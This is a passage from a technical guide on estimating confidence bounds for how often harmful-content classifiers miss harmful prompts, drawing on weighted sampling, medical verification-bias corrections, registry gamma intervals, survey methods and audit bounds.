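For figures that are not plain proportions, such as F1, Anglin proposes a small change to the bootstrap. The modified method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, then redraws sets of n + 2 items and takes the percentiles as usual. For F1, it adds one imaginary item to each of the four outcomes (caught, missed, false alarm and correctly passed).

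For example A, the enlarged data contain 3 misses in 302 prompts, and the interval runs from 0% to 2.32%. With no real misses, the one imaginary miss gives an upper end of 3 in 302, or 0.99%. In Anglin's simulations of plain proportions, this version kept coverage at or above 95% throughout. It also did well for F1 when only 10% of the items were positive. In that setting, with 30 to 100 items in total, the ordinary percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90%.

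The method is a little weaker at lower miss rates than those results suggest. For 300 prompts, a Poisson approximation shows coverage falling as low as about 92%, when the true average is just under one miss per test. When the average is just above three, the interval's upper end can also fall below the true miss rate in 5% of tests, twice the intended share. The exact interval avoids both problems for a plain miss rate, so the imaginary observations are most useful for F1 and other metrics that have no interval formula of their own.

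Adding more than one artificial success and one artificial failure doesn't help. Anglin reports that with two of each, coverage at high success rates sometimes fell as low as 25% because the intervals overcorrected. The binomial formula doesn't reproduce a drop that large. For the procedure as described, it gives coverage of roughly 80% or more at a success rate of 95%. Either figure is a good reason to add only one of each.

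Emergency medicine has a similar problem, since a test for a deadly condition often catches every case in a study. In *Estimating Negative Likelihood Ratio Confidence When Test Sensitivity is 100%*, Marill, Chang and colleagues (2015) sought an interval for the negative likelihood ratio, which is the miss rate divided by the share of healthy patients whom the test correctly clears. Doctors use this ratio to judge how far a negative result lowers the odds of disease. If the test missed no one, the ratio is zero in every set redrawn from the study's patients.

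Marill and colleagues replace the observed sensitivity of 100% with the lowest sensitivity that would produce a perfect result at least half the time. For n patients with the disease, that sensitivity is 0.5^(1/n), or 99.31% for 100 patients. The replacement in effect adds about 0.69 of a miss to the observed count of zero. They then draw 10,000 bootstrap samples at this sensitivity, apply the BCa adjustment, repeat the procedure 50 times and average the upper ends of the intervals.

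In the paper's main example, a test catches all 100 patients with the disease and clears 60 of the 100 without it. The paper's upper limit for the negative likelihood ratio is 0.048, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for four other methods. Multiplying 0.048 by 0.6, the share of disease-free patients cleared, gives a miss rate of about 2.9%. The exact two-sided interval for 0 misses in 100 ends at 3.6%.

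Coverage in their simulations was mostly at or above 95% but fell to 92–93% in some cases. They attribute the dips mainly to the ordinary bootstrap, which their method still uses whenever the sample contains a miss. The 50% criterion is a convention that doesn't follow from the confidence level. Requiring a perfect result to have a probability above 50% would give a narrower interval. The method is therefore a practical way to get an interval for a ratio, but evaluators have little reason to use it for the miss rate alone.

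### Guaranteed or average coverage

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the exact interval should be the default. Agresti and Coull argued for approximate intervals in their 1998 article, *Approximate is better than "exact" for interval estimation of binomial proportions*. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples and Agresti-Coull for larger ones. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval.

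Those who prefer the mid-P interval argue that a 95% interval should contain the true rate about 95% of the time, not 98%, and that the exact interval's extra width wastes data. With no misses, the exact two-sided interval ends at 3.7/n and the mid-P interval at 3.0/n. A team using the exact method therefore needs about 23% more harmful prompts to report the same upper end, which is a lot of extra work if each prompt takes an expert hours to write.

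The case for the exact interval is that a safety evaluation concerns one classifier with one true miss rate, and a method with good average coverage over many possible rates may still do badly at that one. Overall coverage also treats an interval that is too high and one that is too low as equally bad, but a release decision depends mostly on the second kind of error. The next table therefore covers only the upper end of each interval. It gives the result when no misses are observed and the largest chance, across low miss rates, that the upper end falls below the true rate. That chance should be at most 2.5% for a two-sided 95% interval and 5% for a one-sided bound.

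| Method | Two-sided upper end, no misses | Largest chance it is too low | One-sided bound, no misses | Largest chance it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.7/n | 2.5% | 3.0/n | 5% |
| Uniform prior | 3.7/n | 2.5% | 3.0/n | 5% |
| Wilson | 3.8/n | 2.5% | 2.7/n | 7% |
| Mid-P | 3.0/n | 5% | 2.3/n | 10% |
| Jeffreys prior | 2.5/n | 8% | 1.9/n | 15% |

The Jeffreys interval has good average coverage, and the recommendation to use it for small samples is sound if errors in both directions matter equally. But when its upper end is used as an upper limit on a miss rate, it falls below the true rate up to three times as often as it should. The upper end of the Wilson interval is dependable in the two-sided version but slightly too low in the one-sided version, where z is 1.645.

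For a pass-or-fail limit on misses, the exact one-sided bound is a safer default than the approximate methods, and it takes no extra computation. Its guarantee holds only if the prompts are independent, represent the population and have correct labels. Real tests seldom meet those conditions fully, and a violation can matter far more than a few percentage points of coverage, so the second decimal of an exact bound shouldn't be treated as meaningful. These problems don't justify choosing an approximate method for its lower bound, because most of them already make the reported uncertainty too small.

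### How much the prior matters when there are no misses

Suppose three teams see the same result, no misses in 300 harmful prompts, and each reports a one-sided 95% Bayesian upper bound.

The first team uses the uniform prior and gets 0.99%. The second uses the Jeffreys prior and gets 0.64%. The third thinks there is a 10% chance that the classifier is perfect and spreads the other 90% evenly over all miss rates. A perfect classifier is certain to show no misses, while a classifier with a miss rate drawn evenly from 0% to 100% has a 1 in 301 chance of showing none. The test result therefore raises the probability that the classifier is perfect from 10% to 97%, so the third team's 95% upper bound is 0%.

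All three calculations are correct. With no misses, the data rule out high miss rates but can't distinguish among very low ones, so the prior determines how much probability goes to a rate of 0.5% rather than 0.01% or zero. If a larger test also finds no misses, the uniform and Jeffreys bounds both fall, but the uniform bound is still about one and a half times the Jeffreys bound. With ten misses, the Jeffreys bound is only about 4% below the uniform one.

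The uniform prior isn't neutral either. It gives a 50% chance that the classifier misses more than half of all harmful prompts and only a 1% chance that its miss rate is below 1%. Few developers would believe that about a classifier they had tuned for months. However, the uniform prior errs on the side of caution and gives almost the same result as the exact bound. Evaluators can use evidence from earlier tests to build a more informative prior, but they should still report the exact bound beside the result so that readers can see how much of the claim comes from the new data.

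### Which interval to use

| Situation | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| The miss rate must stay below a limit | Exact one-sided 95% upper bound, with any number of misses |
| No misses, and a quick check is enough | 3/n for a one-sided bound, 3.7/n for the top of a two-sided interval |
| A chart or table shows a range for each classifier | Exact or two-sided Wilson interval, the same method for every classifier |
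| Errors in both directions matter equally, and average coverage is enough | Mid-P, Wilson or Jeffreys interval |
| Readers want a probability that the miss rate is below some value | Bayesian calculation with the prior stated, and the exact bound beside it |
| The figure is F1 or another score without a simple formula, and misses are few | Bootstrap with one imaginary item added to each outcome |
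| At least ten misses and at least ten catches | Any method above except Wald, since their upper ends differ by only a few per cent |
| Prompts are related or misses have unequal weights | None of these without adjustment |

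## How a heavily weighted miss can go unseen

In example A every prompt counted equally, so one more miss would have raised the observed rate from 0.67% to 1%. Many evaluations weight their items unequally, so an error on one item can count more in the final figure than an error on another. One more miss on a heavily weighted item can then turn a good result into a terrible one, and the usual error bar doesn't reflect this risk.

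### Where unequal weights come from

Heavy weights most often come from sampling. Reviewers can't read a whole day of traffic, so they read a sample, which usually includes a larger share of the suspicious exchanges than of the rest. If they read one exchange in 20 from some group, each harmful exchange they find there stands for about 20. An exchange's weight is one divided by the probability that reviewers pick it. A medical tutorial, *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), describes the same weights for studies in which only some patients get the definitive test.

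Unequal weights can also come from prevalence, because a test set seldom has the same mix of items as real use. Suppose a test has 100 direct requests, 100 requests spread over several turns and 100 requests disguised as stories, but these make up 90%, 8% and 2% of real harmful traffic. The classifier misses none of the direct requests, 5 of the multi-turn requests and 20 of the stories. The miss rate for real traffic is then 0.90 × 0% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 20%, or 0.8%. A missed direct request would count 45 times as much as a missed story, but the test contains no missed direct requests.

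Evaluators may weight errors by severity, so that a missed request for weapon instructions counts more than a missed request for a crude insult. Some weights reflect prevalence as well as severity. Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never flag ordinary users.

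When several of these apply, an item's weight is their product. The weighted miss rate is

weighted miss rate = (sum of the weights of the misses) / (sum of the weights of all harmful items found, caught or missed)

When all harmful items have equal weight, this is the ordinary miss rate, the share of those items that the classifier misses. Weighting them by severity makes it the share of total harm missed, using the evaluators' severity scores.

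### Example B: one day of traffic

In example B, a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges in a day. The team sorts them into three bands by classifier score and samples each band at its own rate.

| Score band | Exchanges | Reviewed | Weight | Harmful items found | Estimated harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Middle, not flagged | 18,000 | 900 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
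| Low, not flagged | 980,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 0 | 0 |

Without weights, the 3 misses that reviewers found among 403 harmful items would suggest a miss rate of 0.7%. The weighted estimate is 60/460, or 13%. It is much less misleading because it accounts for reviewers having read every flagged exchange but only a twentieth of the middle band.

To get an interval, the team resamples within each band. It has read all the flagged exchanges, so their count stays at 400. In the central 95% of redraws, the 900 exchanges from the middle band include zero to seven harmful ones, which corresponds to 0 to 140 misses and a miss rate of 0% to 26%. Every redrawn set from the low band consists of 1,000 harmless exchanges, so the band that holds 98% of the traffic adds nothing to the width of the interval.

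If one of those 1,000 exchanges had been harmful, it would have represented 980 exchanges. The estimate would have been 1,040 misses among 1,440 harmful items, or 72%.

This can easily happen with a classifier whose true miss rate is above the interval. Suppose the middle band contains 60 harmful exchanges and the low band 98, or one in 10,000. The true miss rate is then 158/558, or 28%. On about 90% of such days, the reviewers' 1,000 exchanges from the low band would include none of the 98. The nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate on only about four days in ten. The true rate would be at most 26% only if the low band held no more than 80 harmful exchanges, or one in 12,250, and reading 1,000 exchanges cannot establish that.

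The estimated number of misses is still unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many samples. The low band would add zero to the estimate on 90% of days and 980 or more on the others, for an average of 98. An evaluator with one day's sample will most likely get one of the low estimates.

### Diagnostics that use only the misses already found

Instead of resampling, the team could use the standard variance formula for a sample drawn in bands. For a band with N exchanges, of which reviewers read n and found a share p harmful, the variance of the estimated number of harmful items is

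N² · (1 − n/N) · p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

The middle band has a standard error of 34 misses. In the low band, p is zero, so the expression is zero even though N² is almost a trillion. The resulting 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.5% to 25.5%. This nearly matches the bootstrap interval, but the agreement isn't reassuring because both methods treat the low band's harmful share as known to be zero.

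Kramár and colleagues use a similar formula for the error bars on their prompted language models. It multiplies each test group's p(1 − p)/n by the square of the group's weight and adds the results. A group with no observed errors therefore adds nothing to the error bar, as if its error rate were known exactly. This did not affect the three language models in the paper, which each made at least one error in every group, but it would have affected some of the probes. One probe flagged none of the very long harmless prompts, to which the weight of 50 applies, and three missed none of the attacks hidden in very long prompts.

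Evaluators who use weights often report an effective sample size as well. It estimates how many equally weighted items would give the same precision, and the usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In example B, the effective sample size is 1,041, out of 3,900 exchanges reviewed. That looks large enough, but it would still be 1,041 if one of the low-band exchanges turned out to be harmful, because the formula uses the weights but not the labels.

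Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the same formula's use in importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to describe another. A 1994 article had praised the approximation behind the formula for not involving the quantity being estimated. Elvira and colleagues take this as a sign that the approximation can only be loose, since the same weighted samples may be good for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another. In their rare-event example, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size always equals the full sample size, yet the error relative to the true probability grows without limit as the event gets rarer.

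They suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the outcome before applying the formula. For the harmful items in example B, this gives an effective sample size of 132. For the misses alone it gives 3, so readers can at least see that the estimate depends on very few of them. But this doesn't show that the low band could matter, and if there are no misses, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

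Another common safeguard is an influence check, in which the evaluator deletes one item at a time, recomputes the estimate and looks for items that change it a lot. Deleting one of the three middle-band misses lowers the estimate from 13% to 9%. Deleting a low-band exchange changes nothing, because its weight of 980 is multiplied by zero when misses are counted. The next table compares all these diagnostics with what they would have been if one low-band exchange had been found harmful.

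| | None harmful in the low band | One harmful in the low band |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated miss rate | 13% | 72% |
| Standard error of the number of misses | 34 | 980 |
| Effective sample size, all reviewed items | 1,041 | 1,041 |
| Effective sample size, harmful items only | 132 | 2.2 |
| Largest change from deleting one item | 4 points | 59 points |

Most of the warnings appear only in the last column, after the reviewers have found the item the team needed to be warned about.

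Some theory helps explain this pattern. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that, under fairly general conditions, the required number of draws grows exponentially with a measure of mismatch between where the sampling concentrates and where the rare event occurs. With far fewer draws than required, the estimate is likely to fall well below the true probability. They also describe an "inherent unreliability" in using the variance computed from the sample to decide whether it was large enough. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) warns that a simulation can underestimate the probability when it overlooks an important region, and calls for diagnostics that could detect this.

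A simulation of medical screening shows how much this can reduce a confidence interval's coverage. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, generated data on 5,000 patients, 10% of them with a disease, and gave the definitive test mostly to patients with high screening scores. They then corrected for the uneven testing and bootstrapped the AUC. When 10% of patients were tested, the nominal 95% interval contained the true AUC only 77% of the time. When 60% were tested, coverage was 93%, but it fell to 67% when that 60% included almost nobody with a low score. Coverage depended on how many missed cases the definitive test found, so testing more patients didn't help when the extra ones all had high scores.

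### Pinterest's daily measurements

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content violating some policy. Although prevalence differs from a miss rate, estimating it poses the same sampling problem, since violations are rare and the company's own models rate some of them as harmless.

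In the typical configurations they list, the system draws between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy, and a language model labels them. (It makes mistakes, which need a separate correction.) With the production settings, an item's chance of selection in each draw is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

where the risk score comes from Pinterest's safety models and ε is a small positive number. The estimate counts each item by its views divided by its chance of selection. The views cancel, so the weight is proportional to 1/(risk score + ε). If ε is negligible, a violating item with a score of 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. The heaviest violations are therefore the ones that the safety models rated as safe.

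The number ε is a floor that keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so they can be selected too. Any content viewed that day can therefore be sampled, and the estimate is close to unbiased over repeated samples. However, a low-scoring violation may still be absent from a particular sample.

Dobi and colleagues compute a 95% interval from a variance formula for weighted ratios. In that formula, a harmless item contributes in proportion to the estimated prevalence, so its contribution is small when violations are rare. If the sample contains no violations, every term is zero and the interval has zero width. They also bootstrap the day's draws and flag estimates that depend mostly on "a few high-weight positives". The flag is useful when the day's sample contains a violating item with a low score, because specialists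 can then check its label. It doesn't help when such an item is in the traffic but not in the sample.

Pinterest has evidence that effective sample size isn't enough. In one simulation, the risk scores were made progressively less accurate. The effective sample size stayed at 43% of the sample and then rose to 49%, but the spread of the estimates grew by 27% and then 63% because the share of violating items in the sample fell from 1.9% to 1.2% and then 0.8%. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show the number of violations beside the effective sample size. The number of violations can also mislead on its own. When the simulated sampling favoured high scores much more strongly, violations made up 20% of the sample, but a few extreme weights dominated the estimates, and the spread of the estimates was 2.9 times as large.

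The simulations measure bias and spread over 500 repetitions, but not how often the published kind of interval contains the true prevalence. The main simulation is also an easy case for unseen violations, because violating items have an average score of 0.8 and, of the roughly 1,500 in the simulated population, fewer than one on average would score below 0.2. The version with the least accurate scores is a harder test, since about 1.5% of violating items score below 0.1.

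Sampling every day helps more than any of the diagnostics. If the low band of example B contained 98 harmful exchanges every day, a single day's sample would include none of them 90% of the time, but the chance of finding none in 30 independent daily samples is only 5%. To benefit, a team would have to pool the days, as Dobi and colleagues suggest for very rare violations. If it looked at each day separately, it would see mostly reassuring estimates, with an occasional spike that looked like an error.

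### Adding one more miss

A simple check shows how exposed an estimate is to a miss that the sample happened not to include:

1. Among the reviewed items that did not count as misses, find the one that would carry the largest weight if it were a miss.
2. Count it as a miss.
3. Recompute the weighted miss rate and see whether the decision would change.

In example B, one more miss at the largest weight, 980, would raise the estimate from 13% to 72%, while one more in the middle band would raise it to 17%. In the test with three kinds of request, a single miss on a direct request would raise the weighted rate from 0.8% to 1.7%. The check takes a minute and, unlike the diagnostics above, uses the weights of items without errors.

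Cronin and Vickers checked how much the results of published medical studies depended on the number of missed cases. One study of a test for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, had 435 participants, but only 122 had the definitive examination. The paper reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for the participants who weren't examined. If one participant with a negative test had turned out to have the disease, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%. The result of a heart scan study was much more stable. The scan missed 32 cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the corrected sensitivity only from 65% to 68% or 62%.

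The result of the check is not an upper bound, and it doesn't measure how likely the extra miss is. One extra miss is a fairly mild scenario, though, because by the rule of three, finding nothing in 1,000 exchanges is compatible with a true rate at which reviewers would find three on average. A valid upper bound for example B is therefore higher than even 72%. If the estimate barely moves, no single unseen miss of the kinds the evaluators sampled would overturn it. The check doesn't cover kinds of harmful item that they did not sample.

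### Items that reviewers could never have picked

Suppose the team in example B had read the flagged exchanges and the middle band but nothing from the low band. A low-band exchange would have had zero chance of being picked, so its weight, one divided by that chance, would be undefined. Anywhere from none to all 980,000 of those exchanges could be harmful. Even if the estimate for the middle band were exactly right, the miss rate could be anywhere from 13% to 99.96%.

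To narrow that range, the team has to assume something about the low band. If it assumes that low-scoring exchanges are never harmful, the miss rate is 13%. If it assumes, more cautiously, that they are harmful no more often than exchanges in the middle band, where the observed share was 1 in 300, the miss rate could be as high as 89%. Both assumptions sound reasonable for a decent classifier, and the team can't choose between them using the reviewed exchanges.

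Medical researchers call this partial verification. Only some patients get the definitive test, and those who screen positive are much more likely to get it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the resulting bias without their authors recognising it. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It calculates the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative screening results, and applies each share to the unverified patients with the same result.

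Cronin and Vickers give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction estimates 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers in the whole abnormal-scan group and 400 × 5/40 = 50 in the whole normal-scan group. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67/117, or 57%. In a real study of needle biopsies for breast cancer, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* found that the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

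The calculation is the same as the weighted estimate in example B, with two groups instead of three bands. It assumes that patients with the same screening result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. Random sampling within each band makes this true by design. The assumption may fail if a doctor orders biopsies because of other symptoms, or if a reviewer picks unflagged conversations because they look odd.

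The correction also requires at least one verified patient with a negative result. Without one, the share of such patients who have the disease is zero divided by zero. Cronin and Vickers advise against computing corrected figures for any range of test results in which nobody had the definitive test. They give the example of a study of a blood test for prostate cancer, whose figures implied no missed cancers among roughly 2,300 men under 60 with low results. Extrapolating from a separate trial in which men had biopsies whatever their result, they estimate that this group contained well over 100 missed cancers.

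A test set built from the classifier's own flags has the same gap, but it is harder to notice. Suppose a team collects 500 past conversations that the classifier flagged and reviewers confirmed as harmful, then reports that the classifier catches all 500. The exact one-sided upper bound for no misses in 500 is 0.6%, but the result was certain before the test began because a conversation the classifier missed could not have entered the set. Testing a new version on the old version's flags is more informative because the new version can miss some of them. However, this still measures the miss rate only among harmful conversations that the old version caught, so it excludes any that both versions would miss.

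Collecting harmful items from user reports avoids depending on flags, but Dobi and colleagues note that some users do not report harmful content they went looking for. Someone who has talked a model into giving dangerous instructions has even less reason to report it, so the misses that matter most may have almost no chance of entering a set built from user reports.

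## Bounding the weighted misses that were not observed

A sample without misses still limits how many misses a band can hold. In example B, reviewers found 3 harmful exchanges among 900 from the middle band (weight 20) and none among 1,000 from the low band (weight 980). The estimated miss rate was 13%. If the low band held 2,931 harmful exchanges, about 0.3% of its traffic, reviewers would still find none in 5% of samples of this size. A 95% upper bound must therefore allow for roughly that many misses.

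Most of the methods below bound the number of misses, M, and the team then converts that number into a rate. Because reviewers read every flagged exchange, they know that the classifier caught exactly 400 harmful ones, so

miss rate = M / (M + 400)

This fraction rises whenever M rises, so a 95% upper confidence bound on M gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate. The fraction rises more slowly as M grows. 400 misses give a rate of 50%, 1,000 give 71% and 4,000 give 91%. When M is large, two methods can therefore disagree by several hundred misses and still give nearly the same rate. If the team had reviewed only a sample of the flagged exchanges, the number caught would also be uncertain, and the team would need a lower bound on that number as well as an upper bound on M.

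### An exact bound in every band

The simplest method is to compute an exact upper bound for each band and add the bounds. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the team divides that 5% among the bands, for instance 2.5% for each of the two unflagged bands.

For the low band, the exact 97.5% upper bound for 0 misses in 1,000 is 0.368%, or about 3,610 misses in 980,000 exchanges. For the middle band, the bound for 3 misses in 900 is 0.971%, or about 175 misses in 18,000 exchanges. The total is about 3,780 misses, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 3,780/4,180, or 90%.

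The total can be too low only if at least one of the two bounds is too low, and the chance of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. This holds however harmful exchanges are spread over the bands, provided that sampling within each band is random and the labels are correct. The total is actually too low less than 5% of the time, because when one bound is slightly too low, the other is usually too high by more than the shortfall.

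The team doesn't have to divide the error equally. With 4.5% for the low band and 0.5% for the middle one, the two bounds become about 3,030 and 220 misses, and the total falls to 3,250, or a miss rate of 89%. Giving most of the error to the band with the largest weight is sensible, but the team has to choose the division before it sees the labels, because otherwise it could try several divisions and report the lowest result.

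Adding the bounds for separate bands gives a loose total when there are many bands. Suppose the team had cut the low band into ten equal parts and read 100 exchanges from each, again finding nothing harmful. With the 5% divided equally among eleven bands, each part could hold up to about 5,150 harmful exchanges, so the bound for the ten together would be about 51,500. That is 14 times the bound for the undivided band, from the same 1,000 reviews. Teams should therefore merge bands that they sampled at the same rate before computing a bound.

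### Gamma intervals from disease registries

Cancer and mortality registries have long dealt with rare events of unequal weight. To compare the death rates of two counties with different age structures, statisticians compute a rate for each age group, then average the rates, weighting each by that group's share of a standard population. A death in an age group with few local residents can then count many times as much as a death in a large one. The registries needed an interval for a weighted sum of small counts, and example B requires the same kind of interval.

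Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, proposed the interval that later work treats as the standard. It assumes that the count in each group follows a Poisson distribution, which is reasonable when harmful items are rare. With weights w and miss counts x, the first step is to compute

y = sum of w · x  (the weighted number of misses)

v = sum of w² · x  (its estimated variance)

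For the upper limit, the method adds one imaginary miss at the largest weight, w_max:

y′ = y + w_max and v′ = v + w_max²

The upper limit is then a percentile of the gamma distribution with mean y′ and variance v′. The method uses a gamma distribution, which is skewed and covers only positive values, because its percentiles give the exact limits for a single Poisson count. If all weights are equal, the method reproduces those exact limits. In a spreadsheet, GAMMA.INV(0.95, y′²/v′, v′/y′) returns the one-sided 95% upper bound.

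In example B, y is 3 × 20 = 60 and v is 3 × 400 = 1,200. Adding a miss with weight 980 gives y′ = 1,040 and v′ = 961,600. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2,990 misses, or a miss rate of 88%. A two-sided 95% interval runs from 12 misses, or 3%, to about 3,650 misses, or 90%.

The one-more-miss check also gives 1,040 misses, but the gamma interval uses that number as the mean of a distribution and takes a high percentile of that distribution. When reviewers have found no misses in any band, the one-sided bound is 3.0 times the largest weight.

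The upper limit has to use the largest weight in the population, which may be higher than any weight in the sample. This matters when every item has its own weight, as at Pinterest. Dobi and colleagues advise setting their floor ε slightly below the lowest observed risk score, so the largest possible weight depends on the day's lowest-scoring content, even if the sample includes none of it. A higher floor would lower both that weight and the upper limit. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) adapts the gamma interval to weighted surveys of this kind.

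No one has proved that the interval always reaches its stated coverage. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, call this a conjecture that every simulation so far has supported. They also note that the interval is often wider than necessary, which has led to several attempts to narrow it:

- Tiwari, Clegg and Zou, in *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates*, spread the imaginary miss evenly over all groups, so it has an average weight in place of the largest one. For the two unflagged bands of example B, the one-sided bound falls to about 1,960 misses, or 83%.
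- Fay and Kim proposed a mid-P version in 2017, which averages the distributions with and without the imaginary miss. Its one-sided bound is about 2,330 misses, or 85%.
- Anderson and Rosenberg's approximation, which US mortality statistics use for rates based on fewer than 100 deaths, doesn't use the largest weight at all. It gives 155 misses, or 28%.

Talih and colleagues tested all four versions on death rates in 3,147 US counties. They treated each county's observed rate as the truth, generated 10,000 artificial datasets from it and counted how often the two-sided 95% interval contained that rate. Coverage rarely fell short when the weights varied little. For death rates from all causes among non-Hispanic Black residents, 207 counties had 10 to 19 deaths and weights whose standard deviation was more than half their mean. The original interval and the Fay-Kim version reached the stated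 coverage in all 207 counties, the Tiwari version in 155 (75%) and the Anderson-Rosenberg approximation in 132 (64%).

Example B is a harder case than these counties because it has only 3 misses, and the weights 20 and 980 have a standard deviation nearly equal to their mean. Two-sided coverage can also look adequate when the upper limit is too low, because a cautious lower limit compensates. Suppose the middle band held no misses and the low band slightly more than 1,890. In 14% of samples, reviewers would find no misses in either band, and the Tiwari version's nominal 95% bound would be too low. The Fay-Kim version has a similar but smaller problem, with an error of up to 10%. The original interval is safer for an upper limit on misses.

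### Effective sample sizes from survey statistics

Survey statisticians usually estimate proportions from samples whose design makes the data more or less informative than a simple random sample. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, adjust the sample size for the design and then apply the exact binomial interval. In what they describe as limited simulations, this interval had better coverage than the normal approximation and two other alternatives. The US National Center for Health Statistics now uses it to decide which proportions are reliable enough to publish.

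Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, gives the steps. For a weighted proportion p with estimated variance var(p), the effective sample size is

n* = p(1 − p) / var(p)

and the effective number of events is n* × p. The program puts both numbers, which need not be whole, into the exact formula. It also reduces n* when the sample comes from only a few clusters, such as a handful of clinics.

In example B, an estimated 60 of the 998,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful (0.006%), with a standard error of 34 exchanges. These figures give an effective sample size of about 52,600, although reviewers read only 1,900 unflagged exchanges. The effective number of events is 3.2, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 151 misses, or a miss rate of 27%.

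This bound is far too low. If the low band held 500 harmful exchanges, reviewers would find none of them on 60% of days, and on those days the bound would almost always be too low. The method estimates variance from the sample, so, like the bootstrap, it treats the low band as certain to contain no harmful exchanges. Good stratification can produce an effective sample size larger than the number of items reviewed, but when a heavily weighted band has no observed events, such a large effective sample size is a sign that the variance estimate leaves out some of the uncertainty.

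If there are no events in any band, p and var(p) are both zero and the formula for n* is undefined. The usual convention is to set n* to the actual sample size. Ward shows this with a national survey of visits to doctors. Among 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44, none involved congestive heart failure, so the program used n* = 376 and returned an interval from 0% to 0.98%. For 440 visits by Hispanic women aged 65 and over, some of which involved heart failure, the survey design reduced the effective sample size to 119. If the design reduced the men's effective sample size by the same proportion, their interval would end at about 3.6%.

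In example B, the convention would also give too low a bound if reviewers had found no misses in the middle band. An exact bound for 0 in 1,900 corresponds to about 1,570 misses, but if the low band held that many, 20% of samples would still contain none. When an observed proportion is zero and its interval is narrow, the health statistics centre sensibly has a statistician review the result before publication.

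The method suits clustered samples with moderate weights and at least a few events in every part that matters, but it may not suit even some ordinary surveys. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* examines it for a 1999 New Zealand gambling survey, which estimated that 0.5% of people were pathological gamblers. The statisticians were concerned about the method because the survey had small clusters and widely varying weights, unlike the surveys in the original simulations.

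### Audit bounds for rare, large errors

An auditor who checks 100 invoices often finds no errors, yet one badly overstated invoice could matter more than all the others. Auditors therefore use methods designed for samples with few or no errors. These methods require a known maximum for each error. An invoice usually can't be overstated by more than its recorded value, so that value serves as the maximum.

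The best-known method is the Stringer bound, which the auditor Kenneth Stringer published in 1963. The auditor samples invoices in proportion to their recorded value and expresses each error as a fraction of that value, called the taint. A correct invoice has a taint of 0 and a completely fictitious one has a taint of 1. Let U(k) be the exact upper bound on a proportion after k errors in n items, and sort the observed taints from largest to smallest, t₁, t₂ and so on. The upper bound on the average taint is

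U(0) + t₁ · [U(1) − U(0)] + t₂ · [U(2) − U(1)] + …

The first term covers errors the auditor didn't find and counts them at the maximum size. Each observed error adds its usual increase to the bound, multiplied by its taint.

To use the bound for example B, the team divides each miss's weight by the maximum of 980. A low-band miss would have a taint of 1, and each of the three middle-band misses has a taint of 20/980, or 0.02. For 1,900 exchanges, U(0) corresponds to 2.99 misses and U(3) to 7.74. After converting back to weighted misses, the bound is

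980 × 2.99 + 20 × (7.74 − 2.99) ≈ 3,030

or a miss rate of 88%. About 97% of that total comes from the first term. Strictly, the method assumes that the team drew every exchange in the same way from one population, so with separate samples from two bands it is an approximation. The Stringer bound is usually conservative in simulations, but no general proof is known that it reaches its stated confidence in samples of every size.

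### Betting against a high average

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops intervals that do have such a proof. The intervals require only that each value lies between known limits and that the sampling is sound. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) describes the main method as accumulating wealth in a game.

For an upper bound, the game tests one possible average, m, at a time. The values X are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In example B, X is 0 for a harmless exchange, 0.02 for a middle-band miss and 1 for a low-band miss. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the values will be lower than m. After each exchange, the gambler's money is multiplied by

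1 − λ(X − m)

where λ is the stake, chosen before seeing the exchange. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of turning one dollar into 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. The team therefore rejects every m at which the gambler would have reached 20 dollars, and the upper bound is the highest m that remains.

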